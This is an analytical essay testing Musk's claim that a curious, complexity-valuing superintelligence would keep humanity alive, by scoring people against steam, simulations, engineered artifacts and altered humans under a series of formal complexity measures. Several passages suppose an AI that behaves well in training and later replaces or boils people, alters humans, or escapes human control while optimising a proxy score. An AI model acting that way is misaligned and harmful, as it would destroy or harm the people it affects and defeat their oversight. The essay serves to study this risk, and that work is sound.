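# Which Formal Measures of Interestingness Would Favour Living Humans

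## The claim that an AI drawn to complexity would keep people alive

A formal measure of interestingness is a rule that assigns a number to an object, a state of the world or a stream of data, and that someone has proposed as a definition of a word such as "interesting" or "complex". Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of these rules since the 1940s, mostly for purposes such as compressing files or telling ordered data from random data. They are relevant to AI safety because of the argument that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would keep humanity alive if it were curious or valued complexity. The reason given is that people are the most interesting thing it could have.

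Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of this claim. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has given curiosity a mathematical definition, likewise predicts that AIs will be fascinated by life. Musk doesn't specify a measure in his version of the argument, but whether it is true depends on which one the AI uses. An AI that pursued a quantity would look for whatever had the most of it, and that differs widely from one measure to another.

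### Musk's statements from 2023 to 2026

Musk set out the idea in July 2023, around the launch of his AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, combines Musk's words from two occasions into a fuller version. In it, Musk says that an AI trying to understand the universe would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". He offered curiosity as an alternative to programming morality into an AI directly, which would require deciding whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI with programmed values could end up with the opposite ones. He called his plan the best thing he could come up with.

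Musk gave a longer account in February 2026, when he spoke with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison on Collison's show Cheeky Pint. He started from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. He argued that understanding requires curiosity and existence, so an AI with that mission would want the universe to contain more intelligence, of more kinds, for longer. It would also want humanity to continue, because it would be curious about where humanity will go. Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed like distinct aims. He said people also try to understand the universe, but they aren't expanding the chimpanzee's footprint. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have made protected zones for them instead.

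Patel asked, "Are humans really the most interesting collection of atoms?" Musk replied, "But we're more interesting than rocks." Patel said that people are still less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk's response, the best part of his case, was that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots or solar cells, and the extra robots would be identical to existing ones. The AI would also "lose the information associated with humanity" and could no longer see how people might evolve. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot, though he conceded that it might also keep humans on Earth. Musk did not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he presented his whole argument as a matter of probability.

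In the same interview, Musk said that one should maximise the "light cone of consciousness and intelligence", the region of space and time that minds could reach. He expects nearly all of that intelligence to be artificial, and the standard could be met without people. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk will be content so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent, whether or not humans survive. That is harsher than Musk's own words, since he described himself as very pro-human and wanted people to come along. He also said that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. That instruction would protect people even if they were dull, so it doesn't support the claim that an AI's curiosity would protect them.

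Musk repeated the argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson, whose podcast *The Builders* premiered on 20 October 2026. Allen's (2026) *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* previewed the interview for the news site Axios and focused on Musk's views on government spending. Musk's remarks on curiosity appear in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, an edited Chinese text of the conversation. He said that a curious AI would want to foster humanity and see what it becomes, and that a future with people on several planets is more interesting than a universe without them. Asked a little later whether AI would take control, he doubted that anyone could give orders to a mind thousands or millions of times more intelligent, and said it most likely would not care about us at all. He compared people to chimpanzees in the jungle, which humans leave in their habitat without managing their lives.

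These two remarks are in tension. They are compatible if "would not care" means that the AI has no wish to rule people, since it could still wish to watch them. But if the AI's interest is what keeps people alive, an AI without that interest has no reason to spare their habitat once it finds a use for the land. The example of chimpanzees is not reassuring, because humans have cleared much of the chimpanzees' forest without ill will towards them, and the species is endangered.

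By December 2026 Musk was giving another reason to keep people. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), a Chinese report on his appearance on a Tablet podcast, he described humans as civilisation's most reliable safety net, because they have proved themselves on Earth and digital superintelligence has not yet. People could be useful as a backup even if nobody found them interesting, and no measure of complexity can confirm or refute his claim.

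### The argument as four premises

The inference from "the AI is curious" to "people live and do well" requires four premises. Let M be whichever measure defines "interesting".

1. The AI values M and acts to raise it (the value premise).
2. M ranks people above everything else that the AI could make from the same resources (the ranking premise).
3. M ranks flourishing people above people in any other condition (the flourishing premise).
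4. M stays the intended measure under strong optimisation, that is, when a very capable system searches for whatever scores highest (the stability premise).

Whether developers could train an AI to value M is a question about training methods, and we can assume they could while examining the rest of the argument. The flourishing premise needs separate support because a measure might well score a siege higher than a quiet town. As for stability, a formula can match its author's intentions in every case the author thought of and still give its highest score to something strange, much as exam results track learning fairly well until a school starts drilling its pupils on past papers.

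Musk's comparisons with Mars and with rocks support only a weak form of the ranking premise. The full premise requires that M(h) exceed M(w) for every w in W that lacks people, where W is the set of world states the AI could bring about with its resources and h is the state in which humanity lives and flourishes. The comparison with Mars shows that M(h) exceeds M(m), where m is one lifeless state. It shows nothing about the other states in W, and the AI was unlikely to choose m, because it would choose the state with the highest score.

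A measure that ranks Earth above Mars may not favour human survival when it is maximised. For example, Earth's surface averages about 15 °C and that of Mars about −60 °C, but an AI that maximised surface temperature would leave nowhere a person could live.

The argument that people take few resources to keep is meant to close this gap by requiring only that the optimum include people, not that people be the optimum. Suppose that people use resources r while the rest of the world is in state e. The AI then keeps them if M(people, e) is at least as high as M(x, e) for every x that it could make from r. A small r doesn't help much. It makes the gain from replacing people small, but an optimiser that goes by the score alone will take a small gain if it exceeds the loss from making the switch. It helps more if M gives little credit for another copy of something that already exists, because people,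 who resemble nothing else, then add a good deal to the total. Musk relied on this when he assumed that the extra robots would be identical. Patel's example of a million varieties of robot removes that assumption, since the AI can choose how novel to make x.

### Five rivals to living people

A rival is something an optimiser could make from the same matter and energy instead of living, flourishing people. Alexander's 2023 reply to Musk contains an example of each of the five kinds of rival below.

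- Noise is matter or data in a random arrangement, such as a hot gas or a memory chip full of coin tosses.
- A record is a stored description of people, such as a scan, that no computer is running. It would preserve the information whose loss Musk mentioned, and it needs no food.
- A simulation is a running computation that reproduces the behaviour of people in more or less detail. An AI that wanted to see how humanity might evolve could run one many times over, changing the conditions each time.
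- An engineered artifact is a non-human object that the AI builds to score well on M. It might be a machine, a new species or a pattern with no function at all, depending on what M rewards.
- Altered humans are people whom the AI breeds, modifies, confines or hurts so that they score higher than people left alone.

Noise, records, simulations and artifacts count against the ranking premise, because in each case the AI could do without living people. Altered humans are consistent with that premise, since people survive, but they count against the flourishing premise. Each comparison has to give the alternatives the same resources. On a measure that grows with size, a planet of people will outscore a teaspoon of almost anything, but we can't infer from this what an AI would do with the planet.

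### World states as strings of bits

Many of the measures apply to strings, which are finite rows of 0s and 1s, so a world state must be encoded as a string before it can be scored. A digital camera encodes a scene by dividing it into a grid, writing each square's brightness, from 0 to 255, as eight binary digits, and storing the squares in a fixed order. To encode a region of space, one divides it into small cells, assigns a binary code to each state a cell can be in, and writes out the cells' codes in order. A history is a series of these snapshots joined end to end.

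If each of n cells can be in two states, there are 2ⁿ possible strings, and an AI that rearranges the region is picking one of the physically possible ones. Cells a metre wide would be too large to record a person's face. If the cells were as small as an atom, the string would record the position of every air molecule in the room, and the molecules would take up far more of it than anything a visitor would notice.

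### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Claude Shannon introduced entropy into communication theory in 1948 to measure how unpredictable a source of symbols is. If the source emits symbol i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will usually be right. Entropy belongs to a set of probabilities, so anyone who wants the entropy of a single string must first supply some, usually by counting how often each symbol occurs in it. Take two strings of twenty digits:

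A = 01010101010101010101

B = 01101000111010010011

Both strings contain ten 0s and ten 1s, so counting digit by digit gives each the maximum entropy of 1 bit per digit. When the digits are counted in successive pairs, A is 01 ten times over, so its entropy drops from the maximum to zero although the string is the same. B contains 10 four times and each of the other three pairs twice, so its entropy is about 1.92 bits per pair, close to the maximum of 2.

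Kolmogorov complexity avoids this dependence on a choice of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed machine print x and stop. The machine must be a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one apart from its limited memory. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of Kolmogorov complexity in the 1960s.

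A program for A can be "print 01 ten times". B shows no obvious rule, so a program for it may have to include all twenty digits. With strings this short, the difference in program length is small compared with the length of the instructions. The difference is clear at a million digits, where a program that continues A's pattern is still one short line, while a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits.

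Using a different universal computer changes K(x) by at most the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, and this limit is the same for every x. No program can compute K(x) for all strings, but compressing x gives an upper limit, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints x.

The conditional form, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as a separate input. If y is B with every digit reversed, K(B|y) is only the length of an instruction to reverse them back. If y is unrelated to x, K(x|y) is about as large as K(x).

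Conditional complexity gives a precise meaning to Musk's remark about losing the information associated with humanity. Let y be a complete scan of a city and x the current state of the city, written in the same code. At the moment of the scan, the conditional complexity K(x|y) is close to zero, since "copy y" is enough to print x. A year later it is larger, roughly by the amount of new information in the city that no short program could compute from the scan.

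## Entropy, description length and structure

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are the simplest definitions of "complexity". A person scores lower on both than the steam an AI could make from the person's body. Researchers have since devised measures that count structure but not randomness. These give steam low scores, but they don't give people the highest scores.

### Boiling a person

Water at a given temperature and pressure could be in any of a huge number W of microscopic states, each specifying the position and motion of every molecule. Its entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives log₂ W, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the actual state. This is Shannon's entropy, which Bédard (2025) derives in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* as the smallest average number of bits needed to report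 an outcome.

At 25 °C, a mole of liquid water has an entropy of 69.9 joules per kelvin and a mole of vapour has 188.8. The human body is mostly water, so 70 kg of water, or about 3,900 moles, can stand in for an adult.

Liquid: 3,900 × 69.9 ÷ (9.57 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁸ bits

Vapour: 3,900 × 188.8 ÷ (9.57 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁸ bits

Boiling a person would therefore multiply the score by 2.7. This would take about 170 million joules, roughly the energy a person gets from food in two and a half weeks, and the vapour would fill a large room.

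All the synapses in a brain together hold very roughly 10¹⁵ bits, less than a ten-trillionth of the entropy of the liquid. Warming the body by a hundred-billionth of a degree would add about that many bits to its entropy.

The steam also has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the person. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) points out that a string drawn at random from a computable distribution has a Kolmogorov complexity close to the distribution's entropy. Because the steam has more entropy, a full record of its molecules would need a longer program than a full record of the person's.

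In his reply to Musk on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that humans may be more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than humans. An AI that valued complexity in this sense might behave well throughout its training and later replace people with noise. He called the scenario exaggerated, but he suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something people would find very boring that scores higher than everything they care about. The figures for steam support his suspicion in the case of entropy.

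The same problem came up in 2012, when a user called Dmytry posted *Complexity based moral values* on the forum LessWrong. Dmytry suggested that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive notion of complexity, since happiness from rich experience seems worth pursuing and happiness from a wire and a battery seems banal. One commenter took the post as a hint rather than a solution, because pursuing complexity at face value "would be pursuing entropy". The reply, apparently Dmytry's own, agreed that a complexity score would be "maximized by heating you up to maximum attainable temperature", or by throwing you into a black hole. The black hole would add far more entropy. By the standard formula for black-hole entropy, a hole with the mass of the Sun gains about 10⁴⁹ bits when 70 kg falls in.

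Another commenter objected that complexity is a result of what people value, not the cause. A set of true beliefs will be consistent, but someone who tries to make their beliefs consistent may change a true one to fit a false one. Similarly, everything people value may be complex even though most complex things are worthless. This objection would stand even if someone found a measure that excluded noise.

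Dmytry answered the problem of noise by saying that people compress random data into the words "random data" because they don't care about its exact content, much as if they had blurred an image. The measures physicists and computer scientists have built to exclude noise do much the same thing.

### Copies and near-copies

Dmytry also observed that the complexity of a whole isn't the sum of the complexities of its parts when the parts have a lot in common, and that moral intuitions about exact duplicates of people are similarly non-additive. The first point holds for Kolmogorov complexity because a program for the string xx can consist of the shortest program for x and an instruction to print the result twice. Hence K(xx) ≤ K(x) + c, where c is the length of the instruction and is the same for every x.

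It also follows from the chain rule, which Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, state as

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) + O(1)

Here x* is the shortest program for x, and O(1) is an error that never exceeds some fixed size. If y equals x, K(y|x*) is also at most a constant.

To print N copies, the program must also include N, which takes about log₂ N bits plus a little more to mark where the number ends. Eight billion identical people would therefore score only about 33 bits more than one of them.

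Real people are near-copies of one another, so the description of a whole population is no longer than about s + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N, where s is the length of the description they share and dᵢ is what person i adds to it. DNA gives a sense of how small each dᵢ is compared with s. One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion letters, or 6.2 billion bits at two bits a letter. Two people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, so a program that already has one person's DNA needs only a list of some 3 million differences to produce the other's. With 10 bits for the distance to the next difference and 2 for the new letter, the list takes less than 40 million bits, or 0.6% of the original. A child of parents who are already in the description adds far less, because the child's chromosomes are pieces of the parents', joined at some 70 points, with about 70 new mutations. Locating each of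 these points and mutations takes about 33 bits, so the child's DNA adds roughly 5,000 bits.

Memories and skills add more, although people share much of those too, including their languages. An AI using such a measure would get most of the shared part s from the first few thousand people. After that, each further person would be worth only dᵢ and would compete with whatever else the AI could make from the same matter.

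This supports Musk's remark that extra robots would be identical to existing ones, because a billion identical robots add only about 30 bits. It also weakens Patel's reply that the AI could make a million varieties. If a short program generates the varieties by working through a list of options, describing the whole set takes only that program and about 20 bits for the number. In the extreme case, the set of all strings of length n takes hardly more bits to describe than the number n, while nearly every string in it takes about n bits. For the same reason, a library of every possible book has a shorter description than one typical book. For variety to add much to the description length, the AI would have to choose its designs at random, and the added variety would be noise.

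None of this applies at the level of molecules. Two robots from one production line differ in the thermal motion of every atom, so each adds about 10²⁸ bits of its own. A copy adds few bits only under a measure that ignores this thermal noise.

### Effective complexity and sophistication

Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity measures only the orderly part of a thing. They defined it as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". Gell-Mann explained the idea with neckties in *Simplicity and Complexity* (2001). A tie with repeating stripes in three colours has little effective complexity, and a hand-painted one has a lot. He didn't count soup stains as regularities, but conceded that to a dry cleaner the stains may be the regularity and the pattern incidental.

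To separate the regular from the random, one imagines a collection of things that share the object's regularities and differ in everything else. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made this exact. Let P be a probability distribution over strings, K(P) the length of the shortest program that computes it, and H(P) its entropy. P is an acceptable theory of the string x if it meets two conditions:

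- x is typical of P, which means that P gives x a probability not much below 2^(−H(P)).
- K(P) + H(P) ≤ K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a small allowance, so that describing x by way of P wastes almost nothing.

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(P) among the acceptable theories. For a page of English, P would have to contain the vocabulary and grammar, while the information needed to pick out this page from others like it would count towards H(P).

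A gas gets a low score because a simple theory covers it, namely that all strings of length n are equally likely. Ay and colleagues proved that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most log₂ n bits plus smaller terms. For a string of 7.7 × 10²⁸ bits that records the steam, log₂ n is only 96. A crystal also gets a low score. A program can specify one small cell of atoms and the number of times to repeat it, so K(x) is small, and effective complexity can't exceed K(x) + Δ. The perfect crystal and the ideal gas are the usual test cases for such measures, and *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* (2010) treats both as having zero complexity.

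Sophistication, an idea of Kolmogorov's that Moshe Koppel later developed, uses sets instead of probabilities. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that contains x. One can describe x in two parts, first the set and then the position of x within it, which takes log₂|S| bits if |S| is the number of strings in the set. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest adequate first part:

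soph(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here c is again a small allowance. S can be the set of all n-bit strings for the gas, and can contain only the crystal itself for the crystal. Both sets are easy to describe. A model of a city that included the position of every pebble would include noise as well as structure. As Bédard and Bergeron put it, "A good map of Montreal is not Montreal itself!" Ay and colleagues showed that a set can replace a probability distribution with little loss, so sophistication and effective complexity are closely related.

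Effective complexity can also depend on who is measuring. *Measuring complexity* (2019) reports that Gell-Mann and Lloyd called it subjective, because the observer decides what counts as a regular feature. In the formal version, an observer can require every acceptable theory to reproduce some property of x. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who insists that a theory of the universe explain why a certain physical constant is about 1/137. Such a requirement can raise the score but can't lower it. An AI free to set its own requirements could therefore inflate the effective complexity of whatever it already had.

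### Statistical complexity

James Crutchfield and Karl Young's measure applies to a process that produces symbols over time. It groups all pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future, and each group is called a causal state. The statistical complexity of the process, written C_μ, is the Shannon entropy of its causal states, which is the average amount of information about the past that an ideal predictor has to store. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls it an objective property of the system, since no one has to choose which features are regular.

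| Process | What the predictor stores | C_μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | nothing | 0 bits |
| fair coin tosses | nothing | 0 bits |
| 0 and 1 in alternation | the last digit | 1 bit |
| a pattern that repeats every p digits | the position in the pattern | log₂ p bits |
| coin tosses, but with a 0 after every 1 | whether the last digit was 1 | 0.92 bits |

A gas whose cells are independent is like the coin. A crystal is like the repeating pattern, so one with a repeating unit of a thousand sites has a C_μ of only 10 bits. According to *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014), the measure should peak between these extremes, but it can behave oddly near them. Suppose someone turns a coin over with probability p at each step. If p is 0.4999, the sequence of faces looks almost exactly like fair tosses, yet the predictor must still store the last face, so C_μ is 1 bit, whereas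 at exactly 0.5 C_μ drops to zero.

The measure can also be close to zero for some highly organised objects, as *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) shows. An almost deterministic string can be intricate even though a predictor has to keep track of almost nothing, and C_μ does not include the complexity of the rules that turn states into output.

An artifact with a high score is easy to design. A machine could toss B coins, print the results, print them again and then start over with new tosses. A predictor has to store each result until the machine repeats it, which takes B/2 bits on average, plus log₂(2B) bits for the position in the cycle. If B is 2 × 10¹⁵, C_μ is about 10¹⁵ bits, the same as the rough figure for all the synapses of a brain. The machine needs about 250 terabytes of storage, which fits on a shelf of hard drives. It scores this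 high because C_μ counts noise that a machine stores and reuses, although it excludes noise that vanishes at once.

Aaronson and colleagues found a similar fault in light-cone complexity, a related measure that scores a point in space and time by how much its past reveals about its future. If only one particle in a cup of fully mixed coffee moves at each step, the past and the future contain nearly the same random arrangement, so the score stays high even though the cup contains nothing interesting.

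Combining dull parts can also produce a great deal of structure. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, shows that systems with several components are typically much more complex than the components together, and sometimes infinitely more. One of his examples mixes a source that always prints the same symbol with a fair coin. Say that the symbol is 1 and that the two sources are equally likely at the start. After n 1s in a row, the chance that the next digit is 1 is

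(1 + 2^(−n−1)) ÷ (1 + 2^(−n))

This probability is 0.75 before the first digit, 0.83 after one 1 and 0.9 after two. It is different for every n, so the mixture has infinitely many causal states, although each source has only one. The result doesn't particularly favour people, because a box of cheap devices can combine many different systems as well as a society does.

### The coffee automaton

Coffee with cream is easy to describe just after pouring, when a white layer sits on a black one, and again once it is uniformly brown. In between, it is full of tendrils and swirls. Entropy rises the whole time, so it can't explain why the middle stage looks complex. Aaronson and colleagues simulated the mixing to test whether another measure would rise and fall as expected.

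They modelled the cup as a square grid, n cells on a side, in which 1 stood for cream and 0 for coffee. All the cream started in the top half. They ran two versions. In the interacting version, each cell held one particle, and at each step the program swapped a neighbouring pair of unlike particles. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles could share a cell, and each moved in a random direction at every step.

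The measure they chose, apparent complexity, is the Kolmogorov complexity of a coarse-grained state. To coarse-grain the grid, they replaced the value of each cell with the average over a small square around it, then sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They estimated apparent complexity by compressing the coarse-grained grid with gzip, a file compressor, and measuring the resulting size. They estimated entropy the same way from the original grid.

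In both versions, estimated entropy rose, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to n, the width of the cup, while maximum entropy grew with n², the number of cells.

Part of this result was an artifact. Where the cup shades gradually from cream to coffee, the averages in some row lie on the boundary between two of the three classes. Tiny random fluctuations push cells in that row across the boundary, and the compressor has to record a meaningless ragged line. To correct for this, the researchers used seven classes instead of three and reset any cell within one class of its row's majority to the majority value. After the correction, the curve for the interacting cup still rose and fell, with somewhat more noise, while the curve for the non-interacting cup flattened.

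A proof explains why the curve flattened for the non-interacting cup. Each particle wanders independently, so with coarse enough squares the averages almost certainly stay close to their expected values, which depend only on the row and the time. A program can calculate the coarse picture from the width n and the time t, so its complexity is at most about log₂ n + log₂ t. For the interacting cup, there was no proof that the complexity stayed small or that it grew large, and a better compressor than gzip might have found a shorter description of the tendrils.

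If the AI maximised apparent complexity, it could outscore a half-mixed cup with a random pattern of cream and coffee blocks. Suppose the averaging squares are g cells wide, and a coin toss decides whether each block of that size is all cream or all coffee. Averaging can't remove randomness on that scale, so the score grows with the number of blocks, (n/g)². In a large enough cup, it exceeds any peak that grows only with n.

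The same is true of people. A human body fills about 70,000 cubic cells one centimetre wide. If each cell can be in either of two states, no arrangement of them can score much more than 70,000 bits. Coarse-graining removes only noise finer than the cells, so a stack of black and white cubes of that size in random order still reaches this limit. A body falls short because neighbouring cells usually match.

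Aaronson and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of what to blur can look arbitrary and might reflect quirks of human eyesight. They answered that physical forces act locally and that large features are easier to observe than small ones. That is a good reason to average over neighbouring cells, but it doesn't determine how wide the squares should be.

### Simple laws and limited computing time

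Sophistication avoids this choice because its definition determines which details are random. However, Aaronson and colleagues showed that it never becomes large for the coffee cup, even when the cup is full of tendrils. Let x be the state of the cup after t steps. The automaton that produced x is a short program that makes random choices. Let S be the set of all states that the program could have produced with about the same probability. Describing S takes only the program and a few numbers, such as n and t. Because x is almost certainly an ordinary member of S, which no short description can single out, S is an adequate model. The sophistication of x is therefore little more than the length of the program, and the tendrils belong to the random part of the description.

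The argument extends to people if the laws of physics are short and the universe began in a simple state, as physicists generally believe. A program containing the laws, the starting state and the elapsed time can then describe the set of histories that includes ours. The time adds little, since the age of the universe takes only about 200 bits to write, even in the smallest units physicists use. The chance events that gave people their particular form count as random detail. A city, a crystal and a cloud of steam therefore all score little more than the laws of physics. Without a limit on computing time, sophistication gives an AI almost no reason to prefer any of these to the others.

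Gell-Mann took the opposite view. In *Plectics* (1996), he wrote that regularities come from only two sources, the fundamental laws and "frozen accidents", which are chance events with widespread consequences. Henry VIII became king of England because his elder brother Arthur died, and that accident led to all the coins, charters and history books that mention Henry. On this view, people have great effective complexity because a long series of such accidents produced them.

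The disagreement is over whether the accident is part of the theory or part of the random detail. A program with unlimited time can include Arthur's death among its random choices and then compute every coin that resulted, so the coins require no additional theory. A historian can't do that calculation and must learn separately that the coins of the period show Henry. Gell-Mann's answer is right for an observer with limited time, or for one who requires any theory to explain the coins.

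With unlimited computing time, a designed object could in principle score far higher than people. Ay and colleagues proved that for every length n there are strings whose effective complexity is close to n, and a similar result holds for sophistication. But an AI can't expect to produce such a string. The output of a short program, with or without coin tosses, almost certainly has low sophistication for the same reason that the coffee does, and the AI is itself a product of simple laws. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that no proof can show that any particular string scores above a certain limit, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

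Their own measure, epiplexity, restores the historian's point of view by limiting the observer's computing time. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and the remainder is time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much time. Uniformly random strings and simple repeating strings both have almost no epiplexity. The output of a cryptographic random-number generator also has almost none. A short program produces it, but no observer with a realistic amount of time can find the pattern.

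Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how much they learned. One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates under each of three rules, all about equally short. Under rule 15 they soon predicted it perfectly, and under rule 30 they made no progress, so epiplexity was low in both cases. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, because it produces moving shapes whose behaviour can be learned, and epiplexity was high. In natural data, text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, and small photographs had the least, since over 99% of the information in them was random.

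The high score of text may be a good sign for people, who wrote it, but epiplexity depends on how much computing the observer has. When Finzi and colleagues increased the computing for rule 54, epiplexity rose and then abruptly fell. It fell because, with enough computing, a network that applied the short rule step by step did better than one that had learned about the shapes. If an AI had enough computing to simulate people from the laws of physics, their score might fall in the same way. Finzi and colleagues think such drops are uncommon. For natural data, they expect more computing to reveal more structure, as long as the amount of computing isn't extraordinarily high.

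A time limit also makes designed objects a practical rival to people as a source of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues raised epiplexity by hiding some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton from the network, which then had to infer them. The more cells they hid, the more the network had to learn, as long as it had enough computing power, and the amount it needed grew exponentially. An AI could build machines that produce such puzzles and match the difficulty to the computing power it has. Training an AI directly on epiplexity would be awkward for now because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, the existing ways of estimating it don't supply the easily computed signal that training needs. An AI that did value epiplexity would have no special reason to get it from people, since the measure counts structure regardless of what the structure is about.

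## Measures of the work behind an object

A short program could produce people, which keeps their sophistication low, but it would have to run for an extraordinarily long time. Two measures count this kind of work instead of the length of a description. Logical depth counts computing steps, and the assembly index counts the steps needed to join parts together. Both rank living things far above steam and most rock, but an AI could make things that score even higher.

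### Logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett described logical depth as "the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history". He treated the shortest program that generates an object as its most plausible explanation, and that program's running time as the length of the object's most plausible history.

The running time of the shortest program is an unstable measure, because a slightly longer program may be much faster. Suppose the shortest program for a string of a million digits has 1,000 bits and takes 10¹² steps, while another has 1,005 bits and takes 10⁷. The five-bit difference is trivial, and using a different computer could make the second program the shorter one. Bennett therefore added a significance parameter, s. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes one of his early versions, in which the depth D(x) is the running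 time of the fastest program at most s bits longer than the shortest. The string in the example has a depth of 10¹² if s is 4 and at most 10⁷ if s is 10.

Another version uses probabilities. Imagine feeding coin tosses to a universal computer as its program. Let P(x) be the chance that it prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the chance that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

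Pₜ(x) ÷ P(x) < 2^(−b)

With b = 20, fewer than one in a million of the random runs that print x finish within t steps. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) requires that every program that prints x in under d steps be at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Any explanation in which x arose quickly must then contain s bits of ad hoc assumptions.

A string of a million 0s is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because a program that contains the whole string and copies it out is fast and close to the shortest possible. A string is deep if a short program can produce it, but no program of similar length can do so quickly. Bennett suggested the second million digits of pi as an example, since they look random but come from a short program that runs a long calculation. He noted that nobody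 had proved them deep.

### The slow growth law

A fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. Suppose x has a short, fast program, and a short, fast procedure turns x into y. Running the program and then the procedure makes y quickly from a short description, so y is shallow too. Bennett called this the slow growth law. A fast process that tosses coins could produce a deep object, but only with a small probability. The law is approximate, because one kind of computer may need t² steps for a task that takes another kind t steps.

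Bennett illustrated the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. The flask soon fills with bacteria if one gets in, and otherwise stays sterile. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into bacteria in either case. The slow growth law explains the difference, since the first bacterium is already deep when it enters. Its descendants add very little depth because copying is quick.

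Organisms are probably deep for the same reason. A genome contains evidence of billions of years of mutation and selection, and nobody knows a short program that could produce one without going through something like that history. Languages, cities and sciences add the effects of cultural evolution. Age alone doesn't make an object deep. An old rock contains isotopes that show how long ago it solidified, but a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly, so Bennett counted it as shallow. The Sun is also old, but its turbulent gas soon erases traces of its past, such as the positions of earlier sunspots.

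Depth avoids the problem that short physical laws caused for sophistication. Bennett imagined replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose digits look random. The organisms in this world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as real ones. An AI that valued depth would also have a reason to be careful with life, because if it destroyed every trace of life, it could not quickly make anything as deep.

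However, the AI would not have to keep much. Bennett wanted a measure that would count a dead body, a book or a fossil as complex, so he based it on an object's structure and not on what the object can do. Asked about bacteria that had just died, he said they were probably still "pretty deep" and would become shallow only after decaying into substances such as carbon dioxide and water. He had also found the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel. He said the tab was so unlikely to exist without a history like ours that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. He thought the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, was deeper than the tab, "but maybe not much".

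A large population doesn't add much depth either, because its members are near-copies of one another. In an example from *Measuring complexity*, one cow is about as deep as one condor, but a cow among a billion others has far fewer deep bits of its own.

### Tables of answers

A computer can also produce deep objects. Bennett's examples include tables of answers to the hardest problems in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may take a very long time to find. A short program can take each problem up to a given size, try every possible solution, and print 1 if any works and 0 if none does. If no method is much faster, the table is deep.

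He also mentioned a table showing which programs eventually stop and which run forever. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) treats the infinite version as deep in a strong sense. No program can complete it, because Turing proved that no method works in every case. An AI could instead mark which programs stop within T steps, with T as large as its computing resources allow. In general, no method of finding this out is much quicker than running the programs.

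The slow growth law applies to the AI as well, so to make something deeper than an organism, it would have to do more computing than the organism's depth. Evolution had a long head start, but depth doesn't count steps that a shortcut could avoid, and most events on Earth left no lasting trace. Bennett, asked whether our universe was deeper than any other conceivable one, guessed that there might be others "with less wasted motion than ours", and an AI could make its own surroundings more like such a universe.

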